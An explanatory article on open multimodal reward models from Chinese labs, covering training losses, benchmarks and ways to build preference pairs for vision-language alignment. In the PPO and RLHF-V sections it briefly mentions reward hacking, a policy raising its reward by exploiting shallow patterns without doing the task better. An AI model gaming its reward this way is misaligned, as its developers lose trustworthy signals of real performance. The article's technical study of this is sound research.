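# Multimodal reward models from Chinese developers for vision-language alignment

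## What a multimodal reward model does and who builds them in China

A multimodal reward model scores or ranks answers about an image or a video in place of a human judge. Developers use it with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. They use its scores to train a VLM, pick the best of several answers, or clean a dataset. Since January 2025, Chinese laboratories and universities have released several open multimodal reward models, including InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward (IXC-2.5-Reward) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Skywork-VL Reward from Skywork AI.

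Two VLMs are shown a photograph of a kitchen table with a bowl of oranges and a blue cup on it, and asked "What is on the table?" One answers "a bowl of oranges and a blue cup". The other answers "a bowl of oranges, a blue cup and a bread knife". There is no knife in the photograph, so the second answer contains a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. Without the photograph, the second answer looks no worse than the first, and perhaps slightly better because it has more detail, so a reward model that reads only text cannot detect the error. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, which in this case would consist of the question with its photograph, the two answers, and a label marking the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected.

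Invented objects are a common failure. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tagged the errors in 895 preference pairs and classified 531 under object existence, more than all other error types combined. Most of those pairs came from cases that small VLMs had got wrong, so the figure describes hard cases, not VLM output in general.

### From VLM to reward model

*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) describes the three parts of most VLMs. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector maps them into the input space of a language model, and the language model reasons over them to generate the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that several reward models build on, the encoder produces a sequence of features, one for each small patch of the image. The projector condenses these into a compact set of visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside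 the tokens (word pieces) of the question. The language model's last layer, the language head, then assigns a probability to every possible next token.

A multimodal reward model keeps nearly all of a vision-language model (VLM). *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language head of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward head, a layer that turns the model's internal state after the last token of the answer into one number. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with its own laboratory's VLM, but its reward head uses an average over all tokens. Both are scalar reward models, which output a number without an explanation. Reusing a VLM saves a great deal of work because it can already relate pictures to words, so the developer only has to supply preference pairs. Both teams also froze the vision encoder, which protects what it learned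 in pretraining but means that preference training cannot recover a small object the encoder has blurred away.

A generative reward model instead keeps the language head and writes its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. *MSRL* (2026) divides the field into generative models and "discriminative" models, which output a score.

### The pairwise loss

A preference pair records which answer is better and not by how much. To learn scores from such labels, developers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

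$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the correct answer about the table and 0.4 to the knife answer. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to about 1.17. A tie gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, but the loss falls more slowly as the gap grows, and at a gap of 3 it is only about 0.05.

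Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question, and the loss does nothing to make scores comparable across questions. In practice, Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between task domains such as general questions, text-rich images and reasoning.

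### What the score is for

Zang and colleagues use IXC-2.5-Reward to train a policy (the model that learns to earn higher rewards), perform best-of-N sampling, and filter data. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) add a fourth use in *R1-Reward*, automatic evaluation of open-ended answers.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. A VLM generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but every question requires generating and scoring N answers. The scores' arbitrary baseline doesn't affect the choice, because all N answers share a prompt.

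Filtering uses the reward model to score an existing training set and discards the low-scoring samples. Zang and colleagues report a strong correlation between low scores and bad samples, and show examples with hallucinated content, empty answers, and images unrelated to the text. The level of the scores does matter here, because a single cut-off across a mixed dataset compares answers to different questions. If chart answers generally score lower than chat answers, the cut-off could discard good chart samples and keep bad chat samples.

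PPO and GRPO train a policy using rewards, while DPO and MPO use preference pairs.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value model alongside the policy to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely when the answer earns more than predicted, and less likely when it earns less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set amount, typically 10 to 30 per cent of its old value, in one update. A penalty on drift from the starting model guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

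Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer's credit therefore depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

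Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the scores can be computed from the policy's own probabilities. DPO replaces *r* in the pairwise loss with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the policy gives an answer divided by the probability a fixed reference copy gives it. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without sampling new answers.

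Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They found that VLMs they trained with DPO alone on large preference sets could repeat themselves and fail to give sensible reasoning. MPO therefore adds two losses to DPO's. A quality loss pushes each chosen answer towards a label of 1 and each rejected answer towards 0, and a generation loss trains the policy to write the chosen answer word by word.

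MPO doesn't require a reward model, but one can help choose its preference pairs. Skywork AI used Skywork-VL Reward this way in the MPO stage of training *Skywork R1V2* (2025), a reasoning VLM.

### Three benchmarks

Developers compare reward models by testing how often they rank the chosen answer above the rejected one in preference pairs with known labels. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

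VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs: 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general requests. For the hallucination and general pairs, Li and colleagues started from existing preference datasets and kept only the pairs that four small VLMs all misjudged. Human checkers then cut these 3,785 candidates to 932. For the reasoning pairs, commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people verified them. The filtering explains some odd results. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B scores 28.3 per cent, far below chance, because it was one of the four filtering models and the test consists largely of pairs it had already misjudged.

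A generative judge is tested on each VL-RewardBench pair five times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the majority verdict counts. Results are summarised as overall accuracy, which weights every pair equally, and macro accuracy, which averages the three categories. Hallucination pairs make up 60 per cent of the overall figure, so the gap between two models can depend heavily on which measure is used. In the table of *Learning What Matters* (2026), Skywork-VL Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by almost seven points on overall accuracy and by 0.3 on macro accuracy.

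*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs collected at Meta in six areas: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions. It scores models by plain accuracy. Labels come from either existing answer keys or paid experts. For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, both answers come from the same VLM, so their style offers few clues about which is better, and experts removed correct answers that relied on faulty reasoning.

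The safety part of Multimodal RewardBench has two halves. One contains questions about pictures of people, such as whether a person is rich or poor, where the right answer is "unclear". The other contains questions about whether a meme is mean. The public release omits the 500 memes because of their licence, so its safety part measures only social bias.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built it in *MM-RLHF* by drawing ten examples from each category of their human-labelled dataset, which covers images, video and safety. Ordinary accuracy (ACC) is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The strict score (ACC+) counts a sample only if the model ranks all of its pairs correctly. A sample with four ranked answers has six pairs, and one mistake fails it. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error on 170 pairs is about 2.3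 points, so small gaps between models mean little. The items also come from the same pool as the MM-RLHF training data, which probably favours models trained on it.

Benchmark rank may also not be enough to decide which reward model to use. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward heads on separate halves of the same data. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. The team also retrained a head on the policy's own answers, using labels from a verifier (a check against a known correct answer). This reduced hallucinations in the policy's captions, even though the head scored lower on every reward benchmark.

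### Who built what

Before 2025, there were few models to test on such a benchmark except general VLMs prompted to act as judges. Yasunaga and colleagues tested only those, because few public VLM reward models with a scoring head existed. LLaVA-RLHF had earlier trained a multimodal reward model on human feedback, but few similar models followed.

The main obstacle was data. Most public preference pairs were text only. Wang and colleagues noted in their MPO work that the multimodal ones mostly dealt with hallucination in natural photographs and left out scientific images and reasoning. New labels took a lot of work. The MM-RLHF dataset occupied more than 50 annotators for two months, and each question that called for a long answer took over eight minutes on average. Prompting an existing VLM to act as judge took almost no work by comparison, and DPO let developers train without any reward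 model. Zang and colleagues argue instead that the lack of reward models forced researchers to use variants of DPO, though both explanations could well be true.

The open models then came quickly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reward-model designs under one training set-up before choosing a scoring head for BaseReward, the last model in the table below.

| Date | Reward model | Builders | Output | Paper |
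|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | IXC-2.5-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory with several universities | one score | Zang and colleagues |
| February 2025 | MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | Kuaishou, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Nanjing University and others | written critique, then a score | Zhang and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Skywork-VL Reward | Skywork AI (Kunlun) | one score | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2025 | R1-Reward | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University, Kuaishou, Nanjing University | written reasoning, then a choice | Zhang and colleagues |
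| September 2025 | BaseReward | ByteDance, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Nanjing, Peking and Tsinghua universities | one score | Zhang and colleagues |

These five efforts are not all independent. Yi-Fan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is first author on MM-RLHF, R1-Reward and BaseReward. The BaseReward experiments use R1-Reward's training pairs by default, and those pairs include MM-RLHF's. Agreement among these three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent papers would be.

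Other developers built reward models for their own VLMs, and the BaseReward paper (Zhang et al.) lists several. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Kuaishou's Keye-VL use generative reward models, and ByteDance's reward model also compares answers with a reference solution. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL has one reward model for text questions and another for multimodal ones. Zhipu's GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses a different reward scheme for each kind of task.

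## Building preference pairs automatically

Human comparison is slow (annotating MM-RLHF took two months), so several Chinese teams generate preference pairs automatically. This requires a source of answers and a way to decide which answer is better. A flaw in either carries over to the reward model, which learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including unintended differences.

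### A stronger model as judge

The most direct approach is to have a more capable VLM rate answers. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), mainly at the University of Hong Kong and Peking University, used OpenAI's GPT-4V to rate answers to 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. The instructions cover general conversation, academic tasks, documents, medical images and red-teaming (attempts to elicit harmful content). For each instruction, the team collected answers from at least four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve, which included GPT-4V.

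GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request. It rated each answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the image) and ethical considerations, and explained its scores. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score became the chosen answer, and tied pairs were dropped from training. The dataset has 399,400 pairs. Rating all four answers in one request kept the cost to about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset.

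Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's judgements with those of human annotators on 200 randomly chosen pairs. GPT-4V agreed with people 76 per cent of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 red-teaming pairs, it agreed with people 71 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent between people. GPT-4V is therefore about as good a substitute as another annotator, but it still disagreed with people on roughly one pair in four, sometimes because it misread the image.

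Averaging the scores can also favor an answer that is less faithful to the image. An answer that scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it beats one that scores 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. The faithfulness and helpfulness scores had closely matching distributions, and the team suspects that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating. The ethics scores do little to separate ordinary answers, since ten of the twelve models averaged above 4.4.

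GPT-4V also rated its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70, against 3.95 for the next best model. It was probably the strongest model in the pool, so its answers may have deserved the higher ratings, but the scores alone can't rule out self-preference. To test whether the ratings carried information beyond a general preference for GPT-4V, the team trained Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always the chosen one. The model's score on the perception part of MME, a general VLM benchmark, fell from 1439 to 1210. Training on the rated pairs instead raised it from 1439 to 1540.

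### A reference answer against the model's own samples

Datasets for supervised fine-tuning already contain questions with good answers, and Zang and colleagues used these as the chosen answers in the preference pairs for IXC-2.5-Reward. For the rejected ones, they sampled several answers to each question from IXC-2.5, the VLM their reward model is built on.

The team's method for picking the rejected answer depended on the task. For general questions and text-rich images such as charts and documents, GPT-4o compared the samples with the reference, and a sample it judged worse could become the rejected answer. For mathematics and instruction following, the team wrote verifier functions that compared the samples with known solutions and labelled the chosen and rejected answers.

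The new pairs draw on 17 source datasets, including ChartQA for charts, GeoQA for geometry, PMC-VQA for medical images and three video datasets. The instruction-following source is MM-IFDPO-23k, from the 2025 *MM-IFEngine* project, which shares several authors with IXC-2.5-Reward. OmniAlign-V, also from 2025, contains open-ended image questions with detailed answers for supervised training and DPO. Zang and colleagues also added 11 existing preference datasets, six of them text-only. One of the other five is VLFeedback, so IXC-2.5-Reward learned from GPT-4V's ratings as well as GPT-4o's.

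This method is cheap, and the rejected answers contain mistakes that a real VLM made. Its weakness is that the two answers usually come from different sources. If references tend to be terse and IXC-2.5 tends to write full sentences, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognise IXC-2.5's style. GPT-4o's judgement doesn't remove this shortcut, because a sample that beats the reference never becomes a chosen answer. The team did partly address differences in length by removing pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

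### Checking an answer claim by claim

GPT-4V and GPT-4o are proprietary, and replacing them with a weaker open model generally gives poor labels. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the labeling task by having the open model check one small claim at a time. The team was mainly from Tsinghua University, with co-authors from Alibaba and elsewhere.

RLAIF-V begins with several answers to the same question from the same VLM. The prompt and sampling settings stay fixed and only the random seed changes, so the answers have much the same style. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, leaving out opinions. It then turns each claim into a yes/no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?". An open VLM looks at the image and assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no". The score of an answer *y* is

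$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y),$$

where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes". Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and the team keeps at most two pairs per question. It also drops pairs with very short chosen answers until the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers is less than one word.

The VLM then trains on the pairs with DPO and generates new answers for the next round. With 4,000 instructions in each of four rounds, it trains on at most 32,000 pairs. That is far fewer than in VLFeedback, but all of them come from the model's own current output. Checking claims takes a lot of compute, though. Collecting data for the 7B model took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with six hours for training.

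People agreed with 66.7 per cent of the preference pairs when the open VLM graded whole answers, and with 96.7 per cent when it graded each claim separately. Yu and colleagues then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B, another open VLM, on each set and measured how many of its image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The rate was 54.5 per cent before this training, 53.1 per cent after training on the whole-answer pairs, and 20.6 per cent after training on the claim-based pairs.

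The same amount of VLFeedback data gave 37.9 per cent. VLFeedback's answers came from other models and its ratings also covered helpfulness and ethics, so this result doesn't show that the open checker is a better judge than GPT-4V. The 96.7 per cent also isn't comparable with the 76 per cent that Li and colleagues reported, because Yu and colleagues count a pair as correct if the chosen answer is at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as correct. VLFeedback's pairs reach 92.3 per cent on this measure.

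The checker doesn't have to be stronger than the model it corrects. OmniLMM 12B, another open VLM, checked its own claims, and training on the results cut the share of its descriptions that contained invented objects from 19.4 to 4.5 per cent. This is plausibly because a model can often answer a direct question about an object correctly even if it would have invented that object in a long description.

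Counting rejected claims doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer can leave out the main subject of the picture without losing points, and a vague answer with no false claims gets the maximum score of zero. It also penalises a wrong colour as much as a wrong diagnosis. If the checker consistently misreads something, such as small print, every pair that depends on that reading will have the same error.

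### Correct final answers and blind continuations

Reasoning questions often have an answer key, which makes labelling simpler. For MMPR, the dataset that accompanies their MPO method, Wang and colleagues sampled responses from a model and formed preference pairs by matching a response whose final answer was correct with one whose final answer was incorrect. This method doesn't require judging overall quality, and the labels are about as reliable as the key and the procedure for matching answers to it.

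Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Wang and colleagues cut an existing answer short and had the model continue it without the image. The original answer is labeled chosen and the new continuation rejected. Without the image, the model has to guess from the question and the words so far, and those guesses resemble many real hallucinations. The labels assume that the original is better, but the guess may happen to be right, or the original may contain a mistake.

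MMPR's pairs may also suit some models better than others. Wang and colleagues gathered them for the InternVL series. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the pairs to train Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and found that plain DPO converged slowly. They attribute this to the mismatch between the pairs and what Qwen3-VL would write itself. Training first on the chosen answers and then running DPO gave the lowest final loss of the three procedures they tried.

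RLAIF-V's pairs seemed to transfer more easily. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucinations in four other VLMs. But that experiment measured hallucinations and the Huawei one measured training loss, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the datasets.

### One question, three sets of pairs

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold four umbrellas on Monday and seven on Tuesday. The question is "How many more umbrellas did the shop sell on Tuesday than on Monday?", and the reference answer is "Three". A VLM produces three answers:

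- **A:** "Seven on Tuesday and four on Monday, so three more."
- **B:** "Eight on Tuesday and five on Monday, so three more."
- **C:** "Seven on Tuesday and five on Monday, so two more."

The IXC-2.5-Reward method uses the reference as the chosen answer and GPT-4o to select a worse sample as the rejected one. GPT-4o would probably select C, giving the pair "Three" over C, but B might also qualify if GPT-4o detects the misread bars. A is correct and more informative than the reference, but it can't become the chosen answer. The pair trains the reward model to treat C as wrong, and possibly also to favor one-word answers.

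RLAIF-V checks each number without using the reference. If the checker reads the chart correctly, it rejects none of A's claims, two of B's (eight and five), and two of C's (five and the difference of two). The pairs are A over B and A over C, and both compare answers in the same style. B and C tie, so they don't form a pair.

Under MMPR's correctness rule, only the final number counts. A and B are both correct, so the possible pairs are A over C and B over C. The second pair is harmful because it favors B, which gives the wrong values for both bars and reaches the right difference by luck, over C, which gives the right value for one bar.

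Applied to this question, MMPR's continuation method might cut A after "Seven on Tuesday and" and let the VLM continue without the chart, which could produce "six on Monday, so one more". Both answers then start with the same words and differ because the VLM couldn't see Monday's bar. This pair is useful for teaching a reward model to look at the chart. But if the VLM had guessed "four on Monday, so three more", the method would have rejected a correct answer.

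### Judging against a rubric

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by Tencent's Youtu Lab, describes a move in preference data from single labels towards finer critiques and rationales. The rubric method that Yu and colleagues developed at Huawei fits this trend because it gives the judge a checklist written for each question.

The Huawei team first had four VLMs answer a large pool of questions and kept those on which they disagreed. This finds hard cases with little effort, but it discards any question on which all four models make the same mistake. Several frontier reasoning models then drafted checklists, and the team used another prompt to merge them into one. The drafting models were given any human answers that came with a dataset, unless those answers were too noisy to trust. The finished pool holds 300,000 instructions with rubrics and can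 be reused for any policy.

Each item on a checklist has a criterion, a reference fact and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential criteria cover what the question asks for, and additional ones cover supporting facts and intermediate steps. The policy writes 32 answers to each question. A VLM judge gives every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, repeats this three times and keeps the median. The total reward is the weighted sum

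$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k* and $s_k$ is the answer's score on it.

The chosen answer in each pair must get full credit on every essential criterion, except that one may get partial credit. The rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. The chosen answer's total must also be higher by a minimum margin, which was 5 in the team's ablations. From the pairs that qualify, the team keeps the four with the largest margins, using no answer more than twice.

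For the umbrella question, suppose the difference of three is an essential criterion with weight 3 and the two bar readings are additional criteria with weight 2 each. A scores 7, B scores 3 and C scores 2. A over C is a valid pair with a margin of exactly 5. B, the lucky answer, isn't used in any pair. It can't be chosen over C because the margin is only 1, and it can't be rejected in favor of A because it meets the essential criterion.

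Yu and colleagues at Huawei compared this method with filtering by final correctness, using the same starting model and training recipe. On three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and multimodal reasoning, correctness filtering lowered the average score from 81.1 to 75.8, while rubric filtering raised it to 82.7. Lucky answers like B may partly explain this surprising drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect and involves only one policy. In a separate test on Huawei's in-house benchmark, removing the rules about essential criteria lowered the score from 61.0 to 58.4. Choosing valid pairs at random instead of by largest margin lowered it by only 0.25 points.

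If the drafting models misread the chart, the checklist will contain a wrong reference fact and the judge will penalise correct answers. Repeating the judgement three times won't help, because every run uses the same wrong fact. Merging drafts from different models reduces this risk but can't remove mistakes the models share. The method also needs 96 judge runs per question, on top of writing the rubrics.

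The table compares the five approaches.

| Dataset or method | Sources and size | Who writes the answers | What decides the winner | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 82,400 instructions and 399,400 pairs, from chat to medical images and red-teaming | 12 VLMs, including GPT-4V | GPT-4V ratings | Li and colleagues |
| New pairs for IXC-2.5-Reward | 17 source datasets covering images and video | Existing datasets and IXC-2.5 | GPT-4o, or verifier functions for mathematics and instruction following | Zang and colleagues |
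| RLAIF-V | 4,000 instructions in each of four rounds, at most 32,000 pairs per model | The policy | An open VLM (LLaVA-NeXT 34B or OmniLMM 12B) checking each claim | Yu and colleagues |
| MMPR | Questions with answer keys and open-ended questions, gathered for InternVL | A VLM, with or without the image | The answer key, or the assumption that blind continuations are worse | Wang and colleagues |
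| Rubric rewards | 300,000 instructions with rubrics, new pairs for each policy | The policy, 32 answers per question | A VLM judge with a checklist | Yu and colleagues (Huawei) |

### Inserted errors and the editing pattern

An even simpler way to make a rejected answer is to put a mistake in a good one. POVID, an earlier preference dataset, adds hallucinated content to answers and uses the altered versions as the rejected ones. The developer knows where the error is, so it doesn't need a judge.

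A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to recognise the editing instead of the visual error. For example, changing "four" to "five" in answer A from the umbrella example gives "Seven on Tuesday and five on Monday, so three more", which a reward model can reject without looking at the chart because the arithmetic is wrong. A VLM that misreads the bar is more likely to produce something like answer C, where the arithmetic is consistent with the misreading, so a reward model that relies on checking the arithmetic would miss the error. Subtler edits can also leave traces, such as an object that fits oddly with the rest of the sentence.

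In a related experiment in the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in their pairs with answers that people had written or corrected, and left the rejected answers unchanged. The new chosen answers were better and the labels more precise, but 25.7 per cent of the trained model's descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 10.1 per cent when both answers came from the same model. The team hypothesises that the model learned shallow patterns in the human answers instead of their content.

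The experiment supports the objection only indirectly. It trained a policy with DPO, not a separate reward model, and the human answers may have hurt because they were unlike anything the policy would write. That mismatch may matter less for a reward model, which doesn't have to write the chosen answers. A direct test would train one reward model on inserted errors and another on natural ones, then compare them on mistakes VLMs made unprompted.

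Sampling both answers from one model, as RLAIF-V, the rubric method and MMPR's correctness pairs do, keeps a reward model from learning to favour one model's style over another's. It doesn't remove every shortcut, because correct answers might still be shorter or more cautious than incorrect ones, which is why RLAIF-V also balances their length. The risk of rewarding a model's style is higher in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V's answers tend to win and have a recognisable style, and in the reference pairs used for IXC-2.5-Reward, where the chosen answer to a general or text-rich question never comes from IXC-2.5. MMPR's blind continuations come from the same model and begin with the same text as the answers they are paired against, but the rejected text always turns to guesswork after the point where the original answer was cut, so a reward model might learn to spot vague or generic endings.

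## Human labels, data cleaning and whose preferences are recorded

Human annotators sometimes notice problems that a model judge misses. One geometry question in the MM-RLHF dataset asks for the length of a side AF but doesn't give enough information to work it out. Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both attempted a solution anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked Qwen2-VL's wrong answer first. The annotators saw that the question was unsolvable and cited this to explain their ranking.

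### Ranking answers by hand

Zhang and colleagues started with over 10 million image questions, plus video and safety material, and cut the pool to about 30,000 questions. Questions with short answers made up 84 per cent of the image pool, so the team resampled long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in a ratio of 4:5:1. It then grouped the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from each. It kept questions with similar wording, because the same question can have a different answer for each image. The final set has 23,763 image questions, 4,235 video questions and 1,999 safety questions.

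Four VLMs answered the image and safety questions, and three answered the video questions. Annotators then rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, and wrote down their reasons. They also ranked the answers to each question from best to worst, which produced more than 120,000 preference pairs. Eight researchers checked samples during annotation and sent poor ones back to be redone.

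The rating guidelines give annotators a reason to prefer a longer answer over a short one that is equally correct. An answer that describes everything correctly gets the second-highest faithfulness rating, but the highest also requires "useful additional details".

If all the answers to a question were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen answer. If they were equally good, an annotator put deliberate errors into one to make a rejected answer. This kept the question usable, but it brought back the editing pattern that makes inserted errors risky.

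Zhang and colleagues argue that models can't yet replace human annotators. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 74 per cent of pairs. But the annotators' rankings are also the answer key, so this test can't show how often the annotators were wrong.

### Correcting only the wrong words

A ranking of two long answers doesn't record which words made one better. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

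$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as describing the image truthfully. $Y_s$ is any shallow pattern that happens to go with the labels, such as a favourite phrase, and a model that learns it may reward hack. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which doesn't mislead the model but means it needs more data.

To isolate $Y_p$, the team, from Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated segments in answers to about 1,400 prompts from a VLM called Muffin. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version became the chosen one. For the photograph of the kitchen table, an annotator would delete the mention of the bread knife and leave the oranges and the cup in the answer. The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Invented or misidentified objects accounted for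 41 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20 per cent, numbers for 17 per cent and attributes such as colour for 10 per cent.

Ordinary DPO would treat every word of these answers alike, although most are the same in both versions. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the corrected tokens extra weight:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

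$y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The divisor $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ stops longer answers from getting higher scores. If 5 tokens in a 60-token answer are corrections, they normally carry about 8 per cent of the weight, but with $\gamma = 5$ they carry 31 per cent.

In a test of detailed image descriptions, 50.5 per cent of Muffin's answers and 12.2 per cent of the trained model's mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The figure for LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from 10,000 labelled samples, was 38.1 per cent. But when people checked 146 of the trained model's answers for errors of every kind, they found a hallucination in 55.5 per cent, down from 74.7 per cent for Muffin. The corrections don't account for all of either drop, because the team also fine-tuned on a human-labelled question-answering dataset and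 stopped cropping training images at random, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions.

RLHF-V trains a policy directly, so these results don't show how well a reward model would learn from its pairs. The later RLAIF-V experiment with human-written answers suggests that human correction may also have a drawback.

### Answers ranked in advance by a reward model

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a labelling process that already includes a reward model. ByteDance's best in-house models generate several answers to each prompt. The team filters out near-duplicates and balances the answers' lengths, and annotators then compare the remaining answers on a five-level scale. The annotators also mark and explain problems such as hallucinations, and select the answer that would need the least editing to fix or improve.

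Before the annotators begin, the latest reward model proposes a ranking, which could save them a lot of work. Five answers form ten pairs, and without this ranking an annotator might have to consider all of them. If the proposed order is right, the annotator can confirm it in four comparisons by checking each answer against the next. ByteDance Seed also claims that pre-ranking makes the labels more consistent and objective, but its account of the preference data includes no measurement of this.

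Labels could become more consistent simply because every annotator sees the same suggestion. Suppose the reward model ranks 20 pairs in 100 wrongly, and annotators who have seen its ranking correct half of them. That leaves ten wrong labels, all matching the reward model's own mistakes. If it tends to favour long answers, its successor will learn the same tendency from labels that people have apparently approved. Annotators who hadn't seen the ranking might also make ten mistakes, but those would be less likely to all share the same bias. ByteDance could measure the effect by having annotators label a random sample without seeing the proposed ranking.

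ByteDance also makes synthetic preference data from prompts with known answers. It generates several responses to each prompt and uses existing VLMs to check whether they match the known answer and follow a required format, such as a line beginning "Final Answer:". Correct, well-formatted responses rank highest, followed by incorrect ones in the right format, then incorrect ones in the wrong format. ByteDance chose this method over inserting errors into responses to avoid the pattern that such edits leave. As with MMPR's correctness pairs, a response that reaches the correct answer by luck can still rank at the top.

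### Skywork's three stages

Wang and colleagues at Skywork AI cleaned and rewrote existing data before adding their own human labels. They began with three public datasets. LLaVA-Critic contains 113,000 image examples with scores and rankings from GPT-4o, RLAIF-V contributes about 83,000 image pairs, and an earlier Skywork dataset contributes 80,000 text-only pairs.

In the first stage, the team removed duplicates and pairs that were very similar in meaning. It also used GPT-4o to help discard pairs with an unclear preference, including those where the two answers were equally good. The team trained a surrogate reward model on the remaining 200,000 or so pairs and used it to score the whole dataset.

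In the second stage, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer if the original one had a low score or scored almost the same as the rejected answer. The team kept 150,000 samples after this step.

The third stage added about 50,000 comparisons that people had judged for correctness and quality of reasoning. Mathematics made up 35 per cent, physics 25 per cent, chemistry 20 per cent, biology 15 per cent and other subjects the rest. Skywork's own reasoning VLM, R1V, wrote 47 per cent of the responses, working directly from the image. For the others, an InternVL model described the image in words, and a DeepSeek-R1 model reasoned from the description alone. The DeepSeek-R1 model couldn't recover details that the description left out, so some of these responses probably contain sound logic based on a missing or wrong visual fact, a kind of mistake that is useful for training a reward model.

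The final dataset has about 190,000 comparisons, roughly 70 per cent of them with images. (The stage totals add up to 200,000, but all of these figures are approximate.)

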